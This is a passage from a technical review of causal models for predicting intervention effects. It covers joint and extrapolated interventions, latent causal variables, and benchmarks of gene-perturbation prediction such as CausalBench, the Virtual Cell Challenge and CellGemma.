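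If X₁ and Y had no hidden common cause, the experiment on X₂ would have been enough to find the joint effect, because its units with X₁ = 0 would show it. The simulated systems in Madapathi's study have no hidden common causes, so this problem didn't arise there.

### Assumptions that make joint effects predictable

Saengkyongam and Silva prove that observational data and data from single interventions determine the average joint effect if the graph is known and every variable equals a function of its observed causes plus Gaussian noise. The proof allows hidden causes to make the noise terms correlated. The treatments can interact in any way, but hidden causes can affect the outcome only through its noise term.

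Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, make a different trade. They let a hidden cause change how strongly its own treatment works, but assume that the contributions of different treatments add up and that each hidden cause affects only one treatment and the outcome. For two treatments, their equations give

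E[Y | do(a₁), do(a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

Each of the first two terms on the right removes the hidden bias from one treatment, and subtracting the last term removes what they count twice. Suppose a shop's average sales are 60 when it chooses to run two advertising campaigns. Average sales are 50 when an experimenter imposes the first campaign and the shop chooses the second, and 48 when the shop chooses the first and the experimenter imposes the second. If the experimenter imposed both, average sales would then be 50 + 48 − 60 = 38.

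In simulations with five treatments, this approach came close to the accuracy of a model trained on joint interventions, but it needed over ten times as much data. Additivity can also fail. Kekić and colleagues cite ecological research in which threats to species reinforced each other, so additive models underestimated the risk of extinction. If only some treatments interact, an experimenter can intervene jointly within each group of interacting treatments and add the results across groups.

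Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, place no restriction on the form of the effects. Instead, the user specifies which interventions change which factors of the joint distribution. If two interventions change separate factors, then

p(both) ∝ p(first only) × p(second only) / p(neither)

In model A from the first section, X is a fair coin and Y copies it with probability 0.8. One intervention makes X = 1 with probability 0.9, and another lowers the copying probability to 0.6. The chance that X and Y are both 1 is 0.40 with no intervention, 0.72 with the first alone and 0.30 with the second alone. The formula gives 0.72 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.54 for both interventions together, which matches the direct calculation, 0.9 × 0.6.

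Interventions that share a factor need more experiments. Suppose there are three on-off interventions, where the first and second share one factor and the second and third share another. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off,

p(1,1,1) ∝ p(1,1,0) × p(0,1,1) / p(0,1,0)

Six of the eight possible experiments then determine the other two. If every pair of interventions shares a factor, predicting the effect of all three together requires the other seven experiments. The theorem also requires the same outcomes to be possible in every experiment, and the example with the hidden coin doesn't meet this condition. It doesn't require an acyclic graph or the absence of hidden causes, as long as the stated factors are correct. But hidden causes can make a single factor depend on all the interventions, and then the method can't predict any new combination.

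Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated biological systems. For a system based on the Sachs protein data, they trained on four single interventions and a baseline, then predicted the 11 remaining combinations. For a bacterial gene network, they trained on ten single interventions and a baseline, then predicted all 45 pairs. Neither system's source data included joint experiments, so the reference answers came from models fitted to the available data.

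Methods did best when their assumptions matched the model used to generate the correct answers. On the gene network, a standard machine learning method with no structural assumptions also did surprisingly well, performing almost exactly like linear regression. Adding up the effects of single interventions can therefore be a strong baseline when interactions are weak. This approach worked less well on the protein system, where the interventions interacted more.

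### New values

SDI's observational data probably included the new values used in its test, but no data includes a larger dose than anyone has tried. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) proves that the relationship between an action A and the average outcome Y within the training range doesn't determine the average outcome beyond that range.

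Extrapolation becomes possible if the action works through an intermediate variable Z that varies more widely than the action does. They assume

Z = MA + V and Y = ℓ(Z) + U

where M is an unknown matrix and V is noise that can take any value. For example, suppose Z = A + V, where V has variance 1, and Y = Z² + U. Training actions range from −1 to 1, but the noise sometimes pushes Z to 3 or higher, so the data contain information about ℓ there. The predicted average for A = 3 is the average of (3 + V)², which is 10. A regression of Y on A alone would only have seen averages between 1 and 2.

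A hidden common cause may link V and U. To correct for it, the method first regresses Z on A, which recovers V as the part of Z that A doesn't explain. It then fits Y as a function of Z plus a separate function of V, and uses only the function of Z for the prediction.

In simulations with a wavy relationship between Z and Y, an ordinary network failed outside the training range. The new method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2, and less well when the range was narrower. Although the theorem covers actions of any size, noise rarely moves Z far from its usual values, so predicting the effects of very large actions would need far more data. The result also requires A to affect Z linearly, and the training data can't show whether that effect levels off just beyond the training range.

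### New targets

An SCM with the right graph and mechanisms can predict the effects of interventions on new targets, but the training data may not determine that graph. In the DCDI section's example, an experiment on X₁, at the end of a chain, could leave two graphs possible, and they gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the effect of a new intervention on X₃.

Prediction also requires knowing what the new intervention does. With a hard intervention, the experimenter chooses the target's new distribution. But if a new drug changes a mechanism in an unknown way, that change can't be learned from data on other drugs. The theorem of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues therefore requires the training data to include every intervention in the new combination.

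Learning the graph is also harder when the targets of past interventions weren't recorded. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) describes two linked variables that become independent after a hard intervention. If X₁ was the target, X₂ must cause X₁, and if X₂ was the target, X₁ must cause X₂. Independence alone can't distinguish these cases, but a change in the distribution of just one variable can.

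Madapathi's training data included interventions on all the variables, so the study tested new combinations but not new targets.

### Latent variables that don't match the variables acted on

The AC-LSCM results above, except the withdrawn ones, come from a version whose networks work directly on the measured variables. Madapathi also tested a version with latent variables, as in the original model. In this version, an encoder converts the measurements into latent variables and a decoder converts them back. When an action targets measured variable i, the program applies it to latent variable i, but nothing in training makes the two correspond.

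Suppose the encoder stores X₂ in its first latent variable and X₂ − X₁ in its second. The decoder can recover both measurements exactly. If X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, the latent values are 2 and 1. An instruction to set X₁ to 3 changes the first latent value to 3, which decodes to X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3, so both variables change and neither has its intended value.

This version performed worst of all the models. On unseen pairs it scored 0.73 in the smaller systems and 0.95 in the larger ones. A score of 1 means doing no better than a planner that ignores the effects of actions. Its graphs averaged 7.9 wrong arrows with 10 variables and 62 with 20, and in the larger systems an empty graph would have done slightly better. Its one-step predictions in the smaller systems were close to those of the comparison models, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

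The wrapper, which overwrites the measured variables instead of the latent ones, cut the score on unseen pairs from 0.73 to 0.28 in the smaller systems. The VAE with the wrapper had the same score, so the causal structure brought no benefit. Removing the sparsity penalty also helped, probably because a sparse graph over the wrong variables discards useful information.

The latent model did much better when it was trained without a sparsity penalty and on data that showed what would have happened at each step under a different action with the same noise. This version scored 0.20 on both kinds of action in the smaller systems, but Madapathi didn't test it on the larger ones. Such training data are easy to produce in a simulator but rarely exist elsewhere.

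Other researchers have worked out when data can identify latent causal variables. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues proved that if all the relationships are linear, one hard intervention on each latent variable is enough, and in the worst case necessary. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible relationship between latent variables and measurements, and doesn't assume that the intervention targets are known. For two latent variables, its proof needs observational data and one hard intervention on each, provided that the mechanisms before and after the interventions don't match in a special way. For more than two, the proof uses two different hard interventions on each variable and requires knowing which datasets share a target.

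Even then, the order and scale of the latent variables remain unknown. For example, the fifth latent variable may correspond to the second real one, measured in different units. The strengths of the causal influences are the same in every solution, but von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the arbitrary scale makes it impossible to predict the exact outcomes of interventions. To set a real quantity to a specific value, someone still has to match it to a latent variable and calibrate the units.

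Soft interventions make identification harder because they leave the arrows in place. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, give an example in which U₂ equals U₁ plus noise. One intervention raises the average of U₁ by 1, and another raises the average of the noise by 1. The same data fit a model whose two variables are U₂ − U₁ and U₂, with an arrow from U₂ − U₁ to U₂. The intervention on U₁ raises U₁ and U₂ equally, so U₂ − U₁ doesn't change and the causal order appears reversed.

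Zhang and colleagues assume that such cancellations do not occur. They also assume that the measurements are suitable polynomial functions of the latent variables and that the data include at least one intervention on each latent variable. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model can predict unseen combinations of these interventions, given unlimited data. The interventions can be soft and their targets unknown.

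Jiang and Aragam recover the graph over the latent variables without learning the variables themselves. They need at most one hard intervention per latent variable and make no assumption about the form of the relationships, but they restrict how the latent variables connect to the measurements. The method may leave the direction of some arrows undetermined.

Saengkyongam and colleagues treat the action as a separate, measured input instead of setting latent variables. They train the encoder so that the average latent values change linearly with the action. Under further conditions, this recovers the latent variables except for an unknown linear transformation and shift. That is enough to predict how new values of the action affect the outcome, though it would not be enough to set one latent variable to a chosen value. In simulations with up to ten latent variables, the predictions were about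 as accurate as those of a model given the true latent values.

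## Gene perturbation: tests on real interventions

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated systems. The main real dataset, the Sachs measurements, covers 11 proteins in a few thousand cells. Experiments that switch genes off or on are now the largest real source of interventional data. In the most common design, Perturb-seq, each cell receives a guide molecule that directs the gene-editing tool CRISPR to one gene. The CRISPRi version reduces the gene's activity, and CRISPRa increases it. Sequencing then counts the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each cell and identifies the cell's guide. Cells with guides that target nothing supply the observational data.

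Researchers train two kinds of model on these experiments. Models such as DCDI represent each gene's mechanism and return a causal graph. Others map the name of the perturbed gene directly to the expression of every gene, without separate mechanisms. Benchmarks have mostly scored the first kind on its graphs and the second on its predictions.

### How the experiments depart from the textbook

CRISPRi usually reduces a gene's expression without eliminating it, and the amount that remains varies from cell to cell. A guide RNA may also repress genes other than its recorded target.

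Feedback loops are common in gene regulation, and most causal methods can't represent them. Suppose gene X activates gene Y, and Y represses X. Weakening X lowers Y, and weakening Y raises X. An acyclic graph can contain only one of these arrows, so it gets one of the two experiments wrong.

The measurements are noisy too. Sequencing detects only some of a cell's RNA, so many counts are zero even for active genes. It also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without the perturbation.

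Hidden cell state, such as a cell's stage in its division cycle, is also a problem because it affects many genes at once. Guides reach cells more or less at random, so cell state doesn't bias the measured effect of a perturbation. But it makes genes vary together, and a method can mistake this for arrows between them, as with the hidden coin in model C. Finally, nobody knows the true graph, so researchers can't calculate a structural Hamming distance.

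### CausalBench

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two published CRISPRi screens, one of a leukaemia cell line (K562) and one of an epithelial line (RPE1).

| Dataset | Cells | Cells without a perturbation | Genes perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
| RPE1 | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

Perturbations had to change at least 50 genes, have at least 25 usable cells and, where this could be measured, lower the target gene's expression by at least 30%. Cells also had to have target expression at or below the 10th percentile of its level in unperturbed cells. This last filter removes cells in which the knockdown failed, but some cells pass it partly because the target was already low for another reason, such as the stage of the cell cycle. Selecting these cells brings back some of the target's dependence on other causes, which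 the intervention was supposed to remove.

The true graph is unknown, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the methods in two ways. One, the biological evaluation, compares the learned arrows with databases of known interactions between genes or proteins. These databases are incomplete and favour well-studied genes, so an arrow missing from them may still be real.

The statistical evaluation uses the 20% of cells held out from training. For each learned arrow from A to B, it compares B's distribution in cells where A was the target with its distribution in unperturbed cells. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far values have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. A method's first score is the mean of this distance over its arrows, and higher is better. The second score, the false omission rate, covers pairs with no directed path from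 A to B in the learned graph. It is the share of these pairs in which perturbing A significantly changed B, and lower is better. A method that returns only a few strong arrows gets a good mean distance but a poor false omission rate.

Methods that received interventional data did no better overall than those that received only observations. The table shows the combined rankings of some of the 12 methods.

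| Method | Training data | Rank on K562 | Rank on RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | Observational | 1 | 2 |
| Sorting by variance | Observational | 3 | 1 |
| DCDI-G | Mixed | 2 | 3 |
| DCDI-DSF | Mixed | 4 | 6 |
| GES | Observational | 5 | 11 |
| GIES | Mixed | 7 | 12 |

GRNBoost uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others and is not designed to infer causation. Sorting by variance is a deliberately simple method from Reisach and colleagues. GIES is the version of GES that uses interventional data, but it ranked below GES on both datasets.

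Part of the trouble was that DCDI could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups, ran it on each group and combined the results. It therefore could not find arrows between groups, and genes in one group could act as hidden common causes of genes in another. DCDI-G's arrows had a high mean Wasserstein distance, but it missed many interactions. It was the only method whose score rose by at least 10% on both datasets when the share of training cells used increased from 25% to 100%.

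Later work suggests that the interventional data contain information the first methods failed to use. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading method from a contest based on CausalBench. The method learns from both observational and interventional data. Its mean Wasserstein distance was up to 43% higher than those of other recent methods, and it had the lowest false omission rate on K562.

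However, a method can score well on the statistical evaluation without learning a causal graph. The held-out cells come from the same interventions as the training cells, so a method can list the pairs with the largest measured effects. Mean Difference, another leading method from the benchmark, does almost exactly that, scoring an arrow from A to B by how much B's average expression changes when A is perturbed. If A affects B only through C, the method still draws an arrow from A to B, and the arrow counts in its favor. Such a list is useful, but it doesn't predict the effects of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before.

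### Clean simulations and real cells

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested the same methods on simulated and real cells. They scored simulated results by F₀.₅, which combines the share of learned arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and gives more weight to the first. A perfect score is 1. In systems of ten genes without measurement noise, the averages were:

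| Method | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|
| AVICI | 0.92 |
| DCDI | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | 0.80 |
| GIES | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.53 |

Interventions did help here, since GRNBoost2 was the only method that ignored them. To become competitive, DCDI needed about 2,800 cells for ten genes and 4,400 for 40. With more than 50 genes, it didn't finish within 48 hours.

The real data came from melanoma cells with perturbations of 221 genes after quality control. There were 160 cells per target on average, but only three for some. Results on these data were unreliable, even though Sprengel and Velten had tried to adapt the methods to real cells. They used a version of DCDI that allows for excess zeros, a version of AVICI trained on simulated gene data, and Bicycle, a neural method that permits feedback loops. Because results were unreliable even with Bicycle, the assumption of an acyclic graph can't be the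 only obstacle. Sprengel and Velten point to noise and to the number of genes that the algorithms can handle.

### Deep models against simple baselines

Models of the second kind don't need a graph, so researchers can test them directly on perturbations left out of training. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that the neural network GEARS did better than its competitors on genes that were never perturbed in its training data. But the competitors were weak, since one predicted that nothing would change and another, CPA, was not designed for such genes.

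Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) ran a stricter comparison in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which are large networks pretrained on millions of cells. They also asked the models' developers to check the code.

The first test covered new combinations of gene perturbations. The data came from K562 cells in which experimenters had raised the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted expression for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. They measured the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

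The additive baseline takes the two single effects, on a logarithmic scale, and adds them:

prediction for A and B = (expression under A) + (expression under B) − (expression in control cells)

If a gene's level is 5 in control cells, 6 under A and 4.5 under B, the baseline predicts 5.5 under A and B together. It never uses the data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

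The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which perturbing two genes together has an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. These were rare, making up 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the deep models found them better than a baseline that predicts no change at all. That baseline finds some interactions by accident, because in most of them the joint effect is weaker than the sum. The deep models seldom predicted an effect stronger than the sum, and they were right even less often when they did.

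The second test used new targets. The models had to predict the effects of weakening genes that no training experiment had touched, in K562 and RPE1 cells. One baseline predicts the average expression over all the training perturbations. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Here Y holds the expression of each measured gene under each perturbation, and b is the average over perturbations. Each row of G contains ten numbers that summarise how a measured gene varied in the training data. Each row of P is the row of G for a perturbed gene. Training fits only the weights W. If two genes rise and fall together, the model predicts similar effects from perturbing them.

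None of the deep models consistently beat either the average or the linear model. With the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat its original version. It consistently outperformed everything else when P came from perturbation experiments in the other cell line. Pretraining on real interventions improved the predictions more than pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells, which added little.

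The comparison used only four datasets and did not remove knockdowns that might have failed, but other studies had similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. *Systema* used ten datasets from six sources and found that predicting the average over all perturbed cells worked about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

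### Why the average is hard to beat

Many perturbations cause a similar response, such as stress or slower growth, in addition to their specific effects. Suppose a study measures four genes, and knockdowns A and B are absent from training. The table shows changes from the control level. The third row is the average response over the training knockdowns. The last row is a model's prediction for A, which has the right pattern of specific effects but overestimates their size.

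| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| B, measured | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Average response | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's prediction for A | −2 | +2 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

The average predicts the effects of A with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 10 for predicting no change. Its correlation with the measured changes is 0.89. But the prediction is the same for A and B, so a biologist can't use it to determine which of them raises gene 3.

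The model's squared error is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, more than twice that of the average. Its correlation is 0.91, only slightly higher than the average's. But if we first subtract the average response from both the prediction and the measurement, the model's correlation is 1, while the average's is undefined because its prediction becomes all zeros. Which of the two looks better depends on the metric.

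A network that has learned nothing specific to individual perturbations minimizes its squared error by predicting the average. Similarly, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real data.

### The dispute over metrics

Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) says the main reply to the negative results is that the metrics are miscalibrated. The example above supports part of this reply, because an error dominated by the shared response can hide what a model has learned about specific effects. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that several recent benchmarks found metrics on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

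A calibrated metric measures a model's score against two reference scores. The lower is the score of an uninformative prediction, such as the average. The upper is the score that a repeat of the same experiment would get, since even a perfect model can't predict measurement noise. Suppose the average has a correlation of 0.3 with the measured changes and a repeat experiment has 0.6. A model with a correlation of 0.45 is then halfway between the two, although 0.45 looks poor by itself.

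Metrics that reward specific predictions have their own weaknesses. The first Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest that the Arc Institute ran in 2025, included a perturbation discrimination score. It checks whether each prediction is closer to the measured result of its own perturbation than to the results of others. The distance is the sum of absolute differences over all genes. If a prediction pₘ for gene m is very large, then

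|pₘ − yₘ| = |pₘ| − sign(pₘ) × yₘ

where yₘ is the measured change. The first term is the same whichever measured result one compares with, so only the signs of the predictions matter. Multiplying all predictions by a large number thus removes any penalty for getting their sizes wrong. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that larger predictions raised this score, and the team in third place rescaled its predictions for this purpose.

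Some participants doubt that RNA is the right thing to score. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* calls it only a fingerprint of the cell's internal state. It argues that tests should measure how well a model does in the application people need it for.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The 2025 contest tested models on new target genes in a cell type included in the training data. The Arc Institute perturbed 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released part of the data for training and held back the rest. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Besides the discrimination score, the organisers measured how well the models identified the genes whose expression changed and the average absolute error over all genes.

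Almost all the models had a larger absolute error than the baseline. The scoring did not penalise results worse than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics, where the Arc Institute saw significant improvements. The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that purely neural approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines. It therefore gave its network each gene's average expression and how often it changed in the training data as inputs. A separate prize for consistency over seven metrics went to a neural model from Altos Labs, which had the best average rank among 50 leading entries. This ranking did not compare the model with a simple baseline.

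The 2026 contest tested models on new cell lines instead. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received only unperturbed cells from each test line and a list of genes to weaken. They could train on any other data, and six metrics determined the final ranking. According to DeepTech's report on the results, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 target genes. The main problem was therefore to predict how a known response would differ in an unfamiliar cell.

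| Place | Team | Score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | Separate modules built on 222 public datasets |
| 3 | Xaira | 0.3263 | Foundation model combined with earlier experiments |

The top five teams all started from real measurements of the same knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. Even Xaira, whose foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, did not rely on the model alone. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers over 200 cell lines. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second without private data or a pretrained foundation model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that perturbation data from another cell line helped most.

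The Arc Institute compared responses to the same knockdown in different cell lines. The measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while those predicted by the ten leading models on the validation data had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned the similarities between cells better than the differences. This is the same failing as predicting the average response, but across cells instead of genes. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models so far add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

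The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly in the validation data, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, so typically fewer than one in ten of its predicted changes could have been right. Performance fell in the glioblastoma line U-87MG, where a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines.

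### A neural model that beats the average

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) reports a neural model that clearly outperforms predicting the average response. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 perturbations. It predicts how far each response deviates from the population average, so training focuses on what is specific to a perturbation and a cell.

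Across 32 tests of genetic, drug and immune-signal perturbations, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model that covers all three types recovered 31%. The table gives the correlations for the genetic tests.

| What was new | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Target, HepG2 cells | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Target, Jurkat cells | 0.45 | 0.35 |
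| Target, K562 cells | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Target, RPE1 cells | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Target, Virtual Cell Challenge data | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Combination, both genes seen | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Combination, one gene seen | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Combination, neither gene seen | 0.55 | 0.49 |

CellGemma did better in every row, so a deep model can now beat the average on unseen perturbations. The improvement was only 0.04 to 0.11 for new genes, but it was larger for unseen drugs in one large dataset, where the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.56. For pairs in which both genes are familiar, the additive baseline is harder to beat, and the comparison did not include it.

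Wang and colleagues also tested CellGemma in the laboratory, which partly provides the kind of test that Turbine asks for. They used it to screen 15,000 compounds for any that would increase a surface protein on thyroid cancer cells, so that engineered immune cells could attack the cancer cells. Some of the selected compounds, none of which had appeared in the training data, increased the protein and made the immune cells more effective. The size of the effect varied between cell lines.

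These prediction results all concern models that map a perturbation and a cell to an outcome. CellGemma can read descriptions of known links between genes, and GEARS uses a database of gene functions, but neither has a mechanism for each gene that a user could replace. The early failures of such models therefore leave open whether structural causal models can predict gene perturbations, and CellGemma may have succeeded without learning one. The evidence on DCDI and Bicycle, from CausalBench and from Sprengel and Velten, concerns the graphs these models learned. Neither benchmark tested whether they could predict the effects of perturbing a gene that was never a target in training, which is where a correct set of mechanisms should help most.
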